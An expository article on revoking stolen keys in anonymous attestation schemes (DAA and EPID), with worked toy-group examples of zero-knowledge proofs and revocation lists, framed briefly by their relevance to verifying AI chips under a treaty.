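# Revoking compromised keys in anonymous attestation: EPID, DAA and the case of AI chip treaties

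## What does a device prove when it attests, and why do it anonymously?

In remote attestation, a computer shows a distant party what hardware it is and what software it runs. A protected chip in the computer measures the software, signs the measurement with a private key that should never leave the chip, and sends the signed measurement over the network. The other party checks the signature and decides whether to interact with the computer. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out a common vocabulary for this exchange in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet.

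In anonymous attestation, a machine proves that it belongs to a large set of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. The two schemes that matter most here are direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which an industry consortium adopted for the security chips in PCs, and Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which two Intel engineers developed from DAA. Both need a way to revoke a private key that someone has extracted from a chip, which is difficult because an anonymous signature carries no serial number to look up. A treaty on AI chips would face the same difficulty if its inspectors relied on anonymous statements signed by the chips.

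### A film service and a stolen key

*Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009) explains attestation with the example of an online service that sells high-definition films. A customer's machine needs a decryption key to play a film, and the service wants to send that key only to machines that will keep it out of the customer's reach, so it asks for an attestation. In a typical exchange, the service first sends a fresh random number, which stops anyone from replaying an old answer. The protected hardware in the customer's machine measures its own configuration, then signs the measurement and the random number with a key called the attestation key. If the signature is valid and the service trusts the configuration, it releases the decryption key.

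The measurement alone proves nothing, because any program can send numbers that describe a well-protected machine. The service has to rely on the signature, which it can trust only as long as genuine hardware alone can produce it.

Anonymous attestation involves three parties besides the device. The issuer, usually the manufacturer, admits devices to a group and certifies their keys. The verifier, which is the film service in the example, checks attestations. The revocation manager maintains the lists that verifiers use to refuse compromised keys. Brickell and Li's *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* treats this last role as separate but allows the issuer to fill it.

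If an attacker extracts the attestation key from one chip, he can write a program that imitates a protected machine, run it on any ordinary computer, and sign whatever measurement the verifier expects. He can also hand out copies of the program, so that a thousand computers pass for the one genuine device and the film service sends its decryption keys to all of them.

Anonymity makes this worse. If the service cannot tell whether two requests come from the same device, Brickell and Li point out, the attacker can use one stolen attestation key to collect decryption key after decryption key. The service may later find one of these in a piracy tool and cancel it, but it has no way to find the others. (Both DAA and EPID let a verifier guard against this by asking for signatures under an agreed name, a basename, which makes one device's signatures under that name linkable, that is, recognisable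 as coming from the same device.)

Extraction is also the only event that calls for revocation. A laptop that has been sold or stolen still contains genuine hardware, so its attestations are still true. A thief who extracts a key but never uses it will probably never be caught, but he does no damage either.

### Certificates that identify, and a key that everyone shares

The obvious design gives every device its own key pair and a certificate from the manufacturer, much like a website's. The device shows its certificate and signs with its private key, and the verifier checks the certificate and the signature. Revocation is simple because the manufacturer only has to publish the bad certificate's serial number. Verifiers then refuse that certificate, and other devices are unaffected.

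The certificate number that makes this possible also allows tracking. A device shows the same certificate to the film service, the bank and the employer, so any two of them can combine their records into a history without knowing the owner's name. One credit card purchase then links a name to the whole history. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, distinguish two properties that a per-device certificate destroys. Anonymity means that an observer cannot pick out the device from a set of similar ones, and it grows stronger as the set grows. Unlinkability means that an observer cannot tell that two messages came from the same device. Cryptography can provide these properties only for the attestation itself. A network address may still identify the machine, and malicious software on it can add an identifier to every message the machine sends.

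At the other extreme, the manufacturer could put the same private key into every chip, making all devices look identical. Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, dismisses this idea because once an attacker extracts the key from a single chip and publishes it, verifiers can no longer tell real chips from fakes. Revoking the key would revoke every device. A usable scheme needs a different secret in each chip, so that one can be revoked without affecting the others, and a way for a chip to use its secret without revealing which chip it is.

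### The privacy certification authority

The first remedy, from the Trusted Computing Group, was a trusted intermediary called a privacy certification authority. The group is the industry consortium that specifies the trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip in laptops and desktops. Each TPM holds a permanent key pair, its endorsement key, and the authority knows the endorsement keys of all valid TPMs.

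1. The TPM generates a new key pair for attestation and sends the public half to the authority, using its endorsement key to prove where the request comes from.
2. The authority looks up the endorsement key in its list. If it finds the key there, it issues a certificate for the new attestation key.
3. The TPM shows the verifier this certificate, which vouches for a genuine TPM and contains nothing about which one.

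A device that wants its dealings with two verifiers to stay separate simply fetches two certificates.

Revocation happens at the second step. If a stolen endorsement key becomes public, the authority computes the matching public key and removes it from the list. The authority can also suspect a key that is used to request far too many certificates, as would happen if many machines shared a stolen key. Camenisch leaves the threshold to each operator's risk policy. A general rule would probably do no better, because a busy honest device and a stolen key in moderate use may look alike.

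The design has two weaknesses. The authority must take part whenever a device wants a new attestation key, so it has to be online constantly while being as secure as an ordinary certification authority, which can work offline. Devices that guard their privacy more carefully need more new keys, which adds to the authority's workload. The more serious weakness is that the authority knows which endorsement key stood behind each certificate. If it colludes with a verifier, or if its records leak, the verifier can identify the device. The scheme therefore leaves one company with the power to track devices, and the public has to trust that company.

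### Group signatures, and the power to open them

Cryptographers already had a way to remove the go-between: the group signature, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. Each member of a group has its own private key, but a verifier checks all their signatures against a single group public key. A valid signature shows the verifier only that some member made it, and no authority has to be online when a member signs.

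Most group signature schemes make an exception to this secrecy by giving a manager a special key that can open any signature, revealing which member made it. This makes revocation straightforward. When the film service finds a pirated decryption key, it looks up the attestation used to obtain it, the manager opens that attestation, and the device's key goes on a revocation list.

Neither DAA nor EPID lets anyone open a signature to identify the device that made it. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) describes its scheme as a group signature whose anonymity nobody can revoke, and EPID follows the same design. Brickell and Li object to opening because a manager who can open one suspicious signature can open every signature, at any time, without the device owners' knowledge. Under EPID, an owner whose device appears on no revocation list can be sure that nobody,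 including the issuer and the revocation manager, is tracing it through its signatures. They concede in the same paper that revoking a key on the evidence of a signature is "much more challenging" when nobody can open the signature.

The mathematics would allow a manufacturer to open signatures, so leaving this ability out was a choice about whom to trust. The case for giving up this ability is strong for consumer products, because a manufacturer that can open signatures holds a record of its customers' activity that courts, governments and thieves may all want. The case is weaker where the devices belong to organisations that have already agreed to inspection.

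The device relies on a credential instead of a go-between. It chooses a secret number, f, and the issuer certifies that number without seeing it, so the manufacturer has no database of customers' secrets that could leak. When it attests, the device proves that it holds a certified secret, and it disguises the credential afresh each time. According to Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture*, this disguise means that an issuer and a verifier who pool their records are no better able to identify the device, a protection the privacy certification authority lacked. They add that the group must be large, since a signature from a group of three devices does little to hide which one signed.

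### Proving knowledge of a secret without giving it away

The device gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything about the secret that makes it true.

If we start with 2 and double repeatedly, taking the remainder after division by 23 each time, we get 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, and then the sequence repeats. These eleven numbers form a cyclic group, meaning that repeated multiplication by one element, called a generator, produces all of them. The size of the group is called its order. When the order is prime, as 11 is, every element except 1 is a generator.

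Computing 2 to the power 7 in this group is easy, and gives 13. Finding the exponent 7 from 13 is the discrete logarithm problem. With eleven elements, one can try them all. The groups used in practice have too many elements for any computer to do that, and for a well-chosen group nobody has published a shortcut that would let an ordinary computer find the exponent in reasonable time. Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, timed their scheme on a 256-bit elliptic curve, where the order has about 77 digits. A device can therefore publish a power of a known number and keep the exponent secret.

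Suppose that a prover has published y = 13 and wants to show that she knows the exponent x = 7. Camenisch sets out the standard method, which is due to Claus Schnorr:

1. She picks a random number r, say 4, and sends t = 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, say 3.
3. She sends s = r − cx, where only the remainder on division by 11 counts. Here that is 4 − 21 = −17, which leaves 5.
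4. The verifier checks that 2ˢ × yᶜ equals t. Indeed 2⁵ is 9, 13³ is 12, and 9 × 12 = 108 leaves 16 on division by 23.

This is convincing because a prover who, having sent t, could answer two different challenges correctly would in effect know the secret x. Her two answers would give two equations in the unknowns r and x, which she could solve for x. A cheat can therefore prepare for only one challenge, and if the challenge is k random bits, the chance that it comes up is 1 in 2ᵏ.

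The verifier learns nothing from the conversation because he could have written it himself. Without knowing x, he can pick c and s at random, compute t from the equation in step 4, and get a record that looks just like a real one. So he can't work out anything from a real conversation that he couldn't work out from one he made up. This assumes that he chooses his challenges at random, as the rules require.

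A device can also make the proof without exchanging messages with the verifier. It computes the challenge itself by putting t and the message through a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the device cannot control the result. The proof then becomes a signature on the message, which anybody can check later. DAA and EPID signatures have this form. They prove something more complex than knowledge of one exponent, since the device must show that it holds the issuer's certificate on its secret f, but they follow the same pattern of commitment, challenge and answer.

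### Why two signatures look unrelated

A scheme that can revoke keys needs some trace of the secret f in each signature, or verifiers could not distinguish a signature made with a stolen key from any other. In DAA and EPID, the device therefore takes an element B of the group, raises it to the power f, and includes both B and the result in the signature. Recovering f from these two values requires solving the discrete logarithm problem, which is assumed to be hard. The schemes need a stronger assumption to ensure that an observer cannot tell whether two signatures were made with the same f.

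The decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption concerns a group with a generator g and two secret random exponents, a and b. It holds if no feasible computation, given g, gᵃ and gᵇ, can distinguish gᵃᵇ from g raised to an unrelated random exponent noticeably better than by guessing. Anyone who could compute discrete logarithms could make this distinction, so the assumption requires discrete logarithms to be hard to compute. In some groups, however, discrete logarithms seem hard to compute but the distinction is easy to make, so a designer has to avoid those groups.

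Suppose one attestation signature contains B and Bᶠ, where f is the device's secret, and a second uses a different base, Bᵇ, which is some power of the first. The second signature also contains Bᵇᶠ if the same device made it, or Bᵇ raised to a different secret if another device did. Telling these cases apart is the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, with B in place of g and f in place of a. An observer who could link signatures made on random bases could therefore solve a problem that cryptographers believe nobody can solve. The proofs that only the issuer can make a valid credential rest on other assumptions, so a failure of anonymity would not automatically let anyone forge credentials.

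Anonymity also protects a thief who signs with a stolen key. A verifier who has caught one fraudulent signature would like to reject the next one from the same key, but to do so he would have to be able to link the two. Brickell and Li still ask for revocation both when the extracted key has been discovered and when the only evidence is a transaction in which somebody used it. In both cases, revocation should affect the rest of the group as little as possible. The verifier needs a test that every signature from the stolen key will fail and every honest device will pass, without letting him recognise an honest device when it comes back.

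## How does direct anonymous attestation recognise a stolen key once it is published?

Direct anonymous attestation lets verifiers recognise signatures made with a stolen secret f only if they know f, either because somebody has published it or because they obtained it another way. Every signature contains a base B and a tag K = Bᶠ, so anyone who knows f can compute Bᶠ and check whether it matches K. This test is only useful if a thief can't sign with a false tag, so most of the scheme is devoted to ensuring that the tag is computed from a secret the issuer has certified.

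### Joining the group

Brickell and colleagues published the scheme in 2004, and Camenisch later explained it step by step with some small optimisations. The issuer first chooses two large primes and publishes their product n, together with three numbers Z, R and S. A certificate on f consists of three further numbers, A, e and v, that satisfy

Aᵉ · Rᶠ · Sᵛ = Z (mod n).

Checking this equation is easy for anyone who has all the numbers. Producing a suitable A means taking an e-th root modulo n, which the scheme assumes to be infeasible without the two primes. (The real scheme splits f into two halves, each with its own R, to save the issuer some computation.)

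A TPM joins the group as follows:

1. The TPM picks f and a second random number, v′. It sends the issuer U = Rᶠ · Sᵛ′, in which the random v′ hides f. It also sends a tag, computed with f on a base derived from the issuer's name.
2. The issuer tests the tag against its list of published secrets and compares it with any tags that this TPM sent before.
3. The TPM gives a zero-knowledge proof that U and the tag contain the same f. To show that U comes from a genuine TPM, it then answers a challenge: the issuer encrypts a random number to the TPM's endorsement key, and the TPM decrypts it and returns a hash of that number and U.
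4. The issuer picks a prime e and a random v″, computes A as the e-th root of Z/(U · Sᵛ″), and sends back all three numbers, with a proof that it computed A correctly.
5. The TPM adds v′ and v″ to obtain v. It keeps f and v inside the chip, while the surrounding computer, the host, stores A and e.

At the end, the issuer knows from the endorsement key which TPM has joined. It also knows A and e, but not f or v.

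The comparison with earlier tags in step 2 lets the issuer renew a certificate on a secret it has already accepted, but refuse to certify a long series of new secrets for one TPM. Without it, a thief who has also extracted the endorsement key could respond to revocation by joining again with a new f. According to Ge and Tate's *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices*, the issuer can also refuse a TPM's endorsement key once somebody has identified that TPM as broken.

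### Signing

To sign, the TPM and its host first choose a base B, either at random or by hashing a basename, depending on what the verifier asks for. The TPM then computes K = Bᶠ.

The host meanwhile disguises the certificate, because the issuer would recognise A. It picks a random number w, divides A by Sʷ, and adds e × w to v to compensate. The certificate equation still holds, but the new A looks random and differs in every signature. The host never reveals e. The TPM and host then prove together that they know numbers f, e and v that satisfy the equation with the new A, and that the same f is the exponent in K. The proof's challenge is a hash whose inputs include the message and a fresh random number from the verifier.

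Proving that two exponents are equal takes only a small addition to Schnorr's method. The prover in the earlier example knew the exponent 7 in 2⁷ = 13. Suppose that she also shows the tag 4⁷ = 8 and wants to prove that its exponent is the same. She uses her random number r = 4 on both bases and sends 2⁴ = 16 and 4⁴ = 3. The challenge is again 3, and her single answer is again 5. The verifier now makes two checks:

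- 2⁵ × 13³ leaves 16 on division by 23, as before.
- 4⁵ × 8³ is 12 × 6 = 72, which leaves 3, as it should.

If she had shown the tag 12, which is 4⁵, the second check would have given 13 instead of 3. In DAA the disguised certificate replaces the number 13, which would identify the device if it appeared in every signature.

The TPM is a small chip, so the designers gave it only the work that prevents forgery, which is everything that involves the secret f. The host does the work that protects privacy. Camenisch argues that the owner loses nothing by this, since a malicious host could identify the device anyway. Once the owner removes the malicious software, later signatures are anonymous again.

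The Trusted Computing Group adopted the scheme in version 1.2 of its TPM specification, and the first chips to implement it were coming onto the market in 2007. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, puts the number of chips with DAA in the millions. The original scheme was slow because it works modulo a number of about 2,048 bits. Elliptic curves allow much faster schemes, and *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Chen and Li, 2008) presents a version built from pairings, which are maps between groups on elliptic curves.

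The group then switched to elliptic curves for TPM 2.0. In that version the chip itself runs little more than a Schnorr proof about its secret, and the host extends the result into a full signature of whichever DAA scheme it uses. The tag is still the base raised to the secret. But TPM 2.0 takes a basename and hashes it inside the chip, instead of accepting the base from the host as TPM 1.2 did, so malicious software can no longer use this route to feed the chip chosen bases and learn about the secret from the tags. The interface still had another flaw that threatened anonymity. Earlier researchers had pointed it out, and Camenisch and colleagues proposed a repair.

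### The private-key revocation list

Suppose someone has extracted f from a chip and posted it on the internet. The revocation manager puts f on a private-key revocation list and sends the list to verifiers. When a verifier receives a signature, it first checks the proof, then raises B to each secret on the list and compares the result with K. If any result equals K, the verifier rejects the signature.

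The group of eleven elements modulo 23 is small enough to do this by hand. A device with the secret f = 7 signs once on the base 4 and later on the base 3. Its signatures contain the pairs (4, 8) and (3, 2), which have no visible connection. Another device, with the secret 5, signs on the base 4 and produces the tag 12. When 7 appears on the list, the verifier computes the seventh power of each base:

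| Signer's secret | Base B | Tag K | B⁷ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 8 | 8 | rejected |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | rejected |
| 5 | 4 | 12 | 8 | accepted |

An honest device can match a stolen key by accident only if both have the same secret. Every base except 1 generates the whole group, so two different secrets below the group's order always give different tags on any such base. Camenisch suggests secrets of about 208 bits, which makes a coincidence too unlikely to matter.

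The thief can't escape the test by changing his tag, because the proof would fail, as it did with the tag 12 above. He can't change his secret either, because the stolen certificate is valid only for the secret 7. Every verifier that has the new list will therefore reject a program that imitates the chip, whatever base the program signs on.

Cryptographers call this method verifier-local revocation because only the verifier does any extra work. Honest devices never receive the list, and their keys and signatures don't change. A verifier can also test signatures it has already accepted against the current list, which could help the film service work out how many decryption keys a thief collected before anyone noticed.

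Verifiers do not need to trust whoever publishes the list. Anyone who finds a stolen key can publish f together with A, e and v. Verifiers can then check that these numbers satisfy the certificate equation, which shows that the issuer certified the secret f. Random numbers will fail this check. The revocation manager is still useful for distributing the list.

### What happens to the device's past

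The calculation that rejects new signatures also links old ones. Once the key, 7, is public, a film service that has kept the pair (4, 8) and a bank that has kept (3, 2) can each test their records. By comparing results, they will find that the same device made both signatures. This works for every signature the device ever made, including those from before the theft.

Brickell and Li acknowledge this consequence for EPID, which uses the same kind of list, and write that they "intentionally design this feature to penalize the revoked platform." They add that an issuer can't use the list to spy on a customer of its choice, because it doesn't know the customer's secret and so can't put it on the list. An attacker has to extract and reveal the secret before it can be listed.

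"Penalty" is a slightly odd word for this loss of privacy, which follows from the publication of f itself. Anyone who finds f on the internet can link the signatures, whether or not a revocation manager lists it. The loss also falls on whoever used the device, who need not be the thief. If a laptop's new owner breaks open the chip, the previous owner's attestations become linkable too. The issuer also holds the tag that each TPM sent when it joined, so it can compute that tag from the published secret and find the matching endorsement key. An owner who never tampered with anything may thus lose all the anonymity that DAA gave him. The rule therefore deters only people who extract keys from machines they have used themselves.

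### Agreed names, counting and local blocks

If the base is random, the verifier can do nothing about a stolen key until f is published. A basename lets it link a device's signatures before then. If a film service requires every device to sign under the name "film service", and that name hashes to 4, a device with the secret 7 will show the tag 8 on every visit. The service can then recognise the device and count its visits without learning its identity.

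Counting works against a thief who hands out a thousand copies of one stolen key, because all the copies show the tag 8. The service can refuse that tag if it appears far more often than one household could plausibly watch films. The service can also identify a stolen key without counting. When it finds one of its decryption keys in a piracy tool, it looks up the attestation that obtained the decryption key and blocks the tag shown there, which is 8. The service does not need to know f in either case.

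Brickell and Li point out that such a block works only for the basename under which the verifier observed the tag. Suppose the bank's name hashes to 3. The stolen key produces the tag 2 there, so the film service's warning about the tag 8 does not help the bank. To connect the two tags, the bank would have to tell whether 8 is the same power of 4 as 2 is of 3. In a group of realistic size, this is the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem again. A thief can therefore take a key that one service has blocked and use it at another.

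If all verifiers used the same basename, a block at one would work at all of them. But the device would show the same tag everywhere, so the film service and the bank could combine their records as easily as if it had shown them an ordinary certificate. Camenisch rules out a fixed base because it leaves the user with almost no privacy.

Many settings lie between a fixed base and a random one. Ge and Tate use the term "variable anonymity" for signatures that a verifier can link only within a certain period. One way to achieve this is to form the basename from the server's name and the date. The film service can then count a device's visits on Tuesday, but the device has a new tag on Wednesday. A short period protects honest customers better but lets the service link fewer visits. It also limits blocking, because refusing the thief's Tuesday tag does not stop the thief on Wednesday. The service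 can recognise the stolen key across all periods only if f has been published.

Privacy advocates, who were among the people DAA was meant to reassure, "were not fond of the named base option," according to Brickell and Li, because basenames let a verifier link a device's transactions. The designers let each application decide which names to use, how often to change them and how many appearances of one tag to tolerate.

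### Less privacy than the scheme it replaced?

The Trusted Computing Group introduced DAA to improve on the privacy certification authority, but Camenisch argued in *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* that DAA is worse for privacy in one respect. Under the older scheme, the authority watched for overused keys, so verifiers did not need to link a device's transactions. DAA removed the authority and left verifiers to count how often each key is used, which they can do only by keeping the same basename for a long time. This also lets them link an honest customer's transactions, such as the films that customer watched week after week.

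This comparison assumes that the verifier insists on counting and that the authority does not collude with the verifier. If random bases are used instead, DAA is at least as private as the older scheme. Still, a film service that fears piracy has good reason to demand a basename, so Camenisch's objection applies to the form of DAA it would choose.

His repair separates the counting from the purchase. The issuer includes in each device's DAA certificate an extra number that is unique to the device, and the device never shows this number to anyone afterwards. A purchase then takes two stages:

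1. The device signs under a long-term basename for whoever does the counting, which may be the film service itself. If its tag has not appeared too often, it receives a one-time certificate. This contains the device's unique number, the name of the service and a random serial number, all hidden from the party that issues it.
2. Later, the device signs for the film service on a random base and presents the one-time certificate. It reveals the service's name and the serial number, and it proves that both of its certificates contain the same unique number without revealing which. The service checks that it has not seen the serial number before.

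The service can now verify that a device asking for a film is within its quota, but cannot identify the device. According to Camenisch, this holds even if the issuer, the counting party and all verifiers pool their records. The TPM needs no change, because the host does all the extra work. The device must wait between the two stages, or the timing alone will link them. Any expiry date on the one-time certificate must also be coarse enough that many devices share it. Camenisch gives an informal argument for these claims but no formal proof.

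The repair preserves the count, but the film service can no longer use a basename to block a pirate. Suppose that the service again finds a decryption key in a piracy tool and looks up the attestation behind it. The attestation has a random base, and its serial number doesn't reveal which tag the pirate used in the first stage, so the service doesn't know which tag to block. A thief who stays within the quota can keep collecting one-time certificates indefinitely.

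### The thief who keeps the key to himself

The private-key revocation list works only if the thief exposes the secret key f, through carelessness or vanity. If he publishes f, or hides it in a program from which others extract it, verifiers everywhere can reject the key. If he keeps f on his own computer and gives away only the films, f never reaches the list.

With random bases, DAA then offers no way to revoke the key. The film service may have proof of the fraud, but it has only a pair such as (4, 8) from the thief. His next request arrives with (3, 2), and the service can't link the two pairs.

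The issuer can't recognise the thief's signatures either, even if it learns which TPM the thief broke open. As Brickell and Li explain, it identified that TPM when it issued the certificate but never learned its secret. The tag it received in the join protocol uses a different base from the thief's signatures, so the issuer can't match the two. It can refuse to certify that TPM again, but the existing certificate remains valid. Camenisch shows how to add attributes to a DAA certificate, and an issuer could use one for an expiry date, which would force every device to join again from time to time. The issuer could then refuse to renew the certificate of a TPM it knew was compromised. This would not help the film service, whose only evidence is a signature that nobody can trace to a TPM.

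In DAA, the service knows that a thief signed (4, 8) but still has to accept (3, 2). To act on that evidence while keeping random bases, the service would have to make the signer prove something about (4, 8), as EPID does.

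## How can EPID revoke a key that only the thief has seen?

EPID keeps the list that DAA uses and adds a second, the signature revocation list. The revocation manager adds the base and tag from each fraudulent signature to this second list, and every device that wants to attest must prove that its own secret produced none of those tags. After one of the thief's signatures is listed, he can no longer give this proof, even though nobody else knows his secret or name.

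### From a piracy tool to one signature

Brickell and Li explain the need for the list with the example of a pirate who keeps his stolen attestation key to himself and puts only a decryption key into a "media ripper", a program that copies protected films. Anyone who takes the ripper apart will find the decryption key, and the service can then look up the one signature that was used to obtain it.

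This works only if the service gives out distinct keys and keeps the signatures. If two customers shared a decryption key, the service couldn't tell which of their attestations was fraudulent. A service that only lets genuine devices log in would need other evidence. In Brickell and Li's first version of EPID, from 2007, the verifier sends such evidence to the revocation manager along with the signature. The manager has to judge the evidence, because verifying the signature proves only that a member of the group made it.

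Suppose the signature behind the ripper contains the pair (4, 8). The manager adds this pair to the signature revocation list, and verifiers send the list to every device that asks to attest. This one entry stops the thief at both the bank and the film service, which blocking a basename could not do.

Emmanuel Bresson and Jacques Stern had already designed a group signature scheme in which signers prove that they are not on a revocation list. Their scheme needs a manager who can open signatures, which means identifying who made them. In EPID, the manager puts the signature itself on the list and never learns who made it.

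### Setting up a group and joining it

The 2007 version extended DAA's original certificate, which used large numbers modulo n. Brickell and Li built the later version from pairings. Its private key is 129 bytes instead of 670, and a signature is 257 bytes instead of 2,800, before any non-revocation proofs. They estimate that it is also more secure. They left out basenames and the division of work between chip and host, but say both would be easy to put back.

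A pairing, written e, takes an element u of one group and an element v of another and gives an element of a third, in such a way that

e(uᵃ, vᵇ) = e(u, v)ᵃᵇ.

(The letter e no longer stands for the prime in DAA's certificate.) The two input groups are G₁ and G₂. The issuer publishes generators g₁ and g₂ for these groups, along with two more elements h₁ and h₂ of G₁. It then picks a secret number γ and publishes w = g₂ᵞ.

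The tags are elements of a separate group, G₃, because a pairing can destroy anonymity. If a pairing accepts both inputs from the same group, anyone can solve the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem in that group by checking whether e(gᵃ, gᵇ) equals e(g, gᶜ), which is true exactly when gᶜ = gᵃᵇ. The designer therefore has to choose a G₃ in which this problem remains hard.

A device joins in three steps:

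1. The device picks its secret f and a random number y′, and sends the issuer C = h₁ᶠ · h₂ʸ′. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows both numbers. The random y′ hides f.
2. The issuer picks random numbers x and y″, and computes A as the (x + γ)-th root of g₁ · C · h₂ʸ″. It sends back A, x and y″.
3. The device adds y′ and y″ to obtain y, and checks that

e(A, w · g₂ˣ) = e(g₁ · h₁ᶠ · h₂ʸ, g₂).

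The device keeps A, x, y and f as its private key. The equation holds because w · g₂ˣ is g₂ raised to the power x + γ, and in the pairing this exponent can be moved to A, where it cancels the root. Anyone can check the equation without knowing γ, but taking the root requires γ, which only the issuer knows.

The group modulo 23 is small enough to look up every exponent, so a toy pairing can multiply them, giving e(2ᵃ, 2ᵇ) = 2ᵃᵇ. A real pairing gets the same result without anyone knowing the exponents. Let g₁ = g₂ = 2, h₁ = 8 and h₂ = 4, and let the issuer's secret be γ = 4, so that w = 16. A device with f = 7 and y = 1 needs a root of 2 × 8⁷ × 4, which is 4 modulo 23. If the issuer picks x = 2, then x + γ = 6, so it must take the sixth root of 4, which is 16. The left side of the equation is e(16, 18) = e(2⁴, 2⁶) = 2²⁴, which is 4 modulo 23. The right side is e(4, 2), which is also 4.

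Brickell and Li require the issuer to admit devices one at a time. Their security proof extracts f from a dishonest device by running it twice from the same point, as in the argument for Schnorr's method, and this extraction fails when several devices join at once. They mention two techniques that would allow devices to join in parallel.

### Signing and verifying

To sign a message, the device does the following:

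1. It picks a random base B in G₃ and computes the tag K = Bᶠ.
2. It picks a random number a and disguises A as T = A · h₂ᵃ. Since a is random, T could be any element of G₁, and the issuer can't recognise A in it.
3. It proves that it holds a certificate behind T, and that the secret in this certificate is the exponent in K.
4. It adds a non-revocation proof for each entry on the signature revocation list.

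For step 3, the device needs an equation in which its secrets appear only as exponents. Pairing T with w · g₂ˣ gives what A would have given, multiplied by e(h₂ᵃ, w · g₂ˣ). If we split both sides into their factors and write b for y + ax, we get

e(T, w) · e(T, g₂)ˣ = e(g₁, g₂) · e(h₁, g₂)ᶠ · e(h₂, g₂)ᵇ · e(h₂, w)ᵃ.

The verifier can compute all six pairings, since they involve only T and the group public key. The device uses Schnorr's method to prove that it knows the four exponents x, f, b and a, with one random number and one answer for each. As in DAA, a shared answer for f ties the certificate to the tag.

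The verifier first checks this proof and rejects the signature as invalid if the proof fails. It then treats the signer as revoked if the tag matches a secret on the private-key revocation list, as in DAA, or if a non-revocation proof fails.

The revocation manager runs a check before adding an entry to either list. If someone sends him an exposed private key, he confirms that it satisfies the join equation and then lists f. If someone sends him a fraudulent signature, he confirms that a group member made it and then lists its base and tag. This second check keeps out invented pairs.

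### Proving that two exponents differ

Each entry on the signature revocation list is a pair (Bᵢ, Kᵢ), and the signer must show that Bᵢᶠ is not Kᵢ. DAA already contains a proof that two exponents are equal, but here the signer must prove that two exponents differ while knowing only its own, because the other is the thief's secret.

Camenisch and Shoup, in *Practical Verifiable Encryption and Decryption*, developed a proof for this situation, which EPID can use. They wanted it for a different purpose, to let someone who decrypts a message prove that it does or does not match a claimed text. Applied to a signer whose own signature contains B and K = Bᶠ, it runs as follows:

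1. The signer picks a random number r and publishes D = (Bᵢᶠ / Kᵢ)ʳ.
2. The signer proves that it knows two numbers, u and r, for which D = Bᵢᵘ / Kᵢʳ and Bᵘ = Kʳ. An honest signer uses u = f × r.
3. The verifier checks this proof and rejects the signer if D = 1.

The equation Bᵘ = Kʳ ties D to f, the secret behind the signer's own tag. Since K is Bᶠ, the equation holds only if u is f × r. Substituting that into the other equation gives D = (Bᵢᶠ / Kᵢ)ʳ, as the signer should have computed it. If the signer's secret produced the listed tag, the fraction is 1, so D is 1 whatever r is. A D other than 1 therefore proves that the secret didn't produce that tag.

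Take the listed pair (4, 8) and an honest device with the secret 5, which is signing on the base 3 with the tag 13. It computes 4⁵ = 12 and divides by 8, which gives 13, because 13 × 8 leaves 12. With r = 3, it publishes D = 13³ = 12. Its other number is u = 5 × 3 = 15, which leaves 4 on division by 11. Both equations hold:

- 4⁴ / 8³ is 3 / 6, which is 12, because 12 × 6 leaves 3.
- 3⁴ and 13³ both leave 12.

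The device uses Schnorr's method to prove that it knows u and r without showing them to the verifier. It gives one answer for u and one for r, and these two answers must satisfy both equations.

The thief, whose secret is 7, now signs on the base 3 with the tag 2. He computes 4⁷ = 8, divides by the listed tag 8, and gets 1. No choice of r helps him:

| Signer's secret f | 4ᶠ | 4ᶠ / 8 | r | D | Result |
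|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 13 | 3 | 12 | accepted |
| 5 | 12 | 13 | 6 | 6 | accepted |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 1 | rejected |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 | rejected |

He could try to publish D = 12 anyway, but he would then need numbers u and r with 3ᵘ = 2ʳ and 4ᵘ / 8ʳ = 12. The first condition forces u = 7r, and 4⁷ʳ always equals 8ʳ, so the fraction is always 1. An honest device gets D = 1 only if it picks r = 0. With a 256-bit order this will never happen in practice, and the device can also exclude zero.

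### What the random number hides

If the signer published Bᵢᶠ / Kᵢ and proved that it is not 1, verifiers could link its attestations. In the example, the honest device would publish 13, and the verifier could multiply by 8 to recover 12, the device's tag on the base 4. The device would publish the same number whenever a verifier sent it a list containing (4, 8). The film service and the bank both send that list, so they could compare numbers to tell which attestations came from the same device. The listed base would act like a basename that every verifier had agreed on, which random bases are supposed to prevent.

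Camenisch and Shoup criticise an earlier proof by Markus Michels and Michael Stadler for revealing this same power, so that the proof isn't zero-knowledge. With the random exponent r, the device is equally likely to publish any of the ten elements other than 1, whether its secret is 5 or any other that isn't on the list. A verifier could therefore have picked D at random himself, and learns from it only that the device did not make the listed signature.

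### Why the verifier has to send the newest list

A signer's proof covers only the entries on the list it received. If the film service sent last month's list, a thief whose signature was added last week would pass. Brickell and Li therefore make the verifier responsible for fetching the latest list and sending it in the challenge with a fresh random number. The revocation manager signs each version of the list so that devices can confirm where it came from. The verifier must then check the proofs against the list it sent, because they would not match any other.

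A device that finds itself on the list can stop without answering. The verifier sees only that the exchange broke off, so it can't tell whether the other party was a revoked device or had never been a member. The thief, however, can raise each listed base to his own secret, find that (4, 8) matches, and see which of his purchases got his key revoked.

The two lists differ in whether a verifier can use them to recheck signatures it has already accepted. Suppose the film service accepted (3, 2) in March and (4, 8) was added to the signature revocation list in April. The March signature contains no proof about (4, 8), and only someone who knows f can make one. The service can't tell on its own whether the same key made both pairs, so it has to ask its customers to attest again with the new list. If the thief's secret 7 later becomes public, the service can test the March signature at once, using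 only the pair (3, 2) and the number 7.

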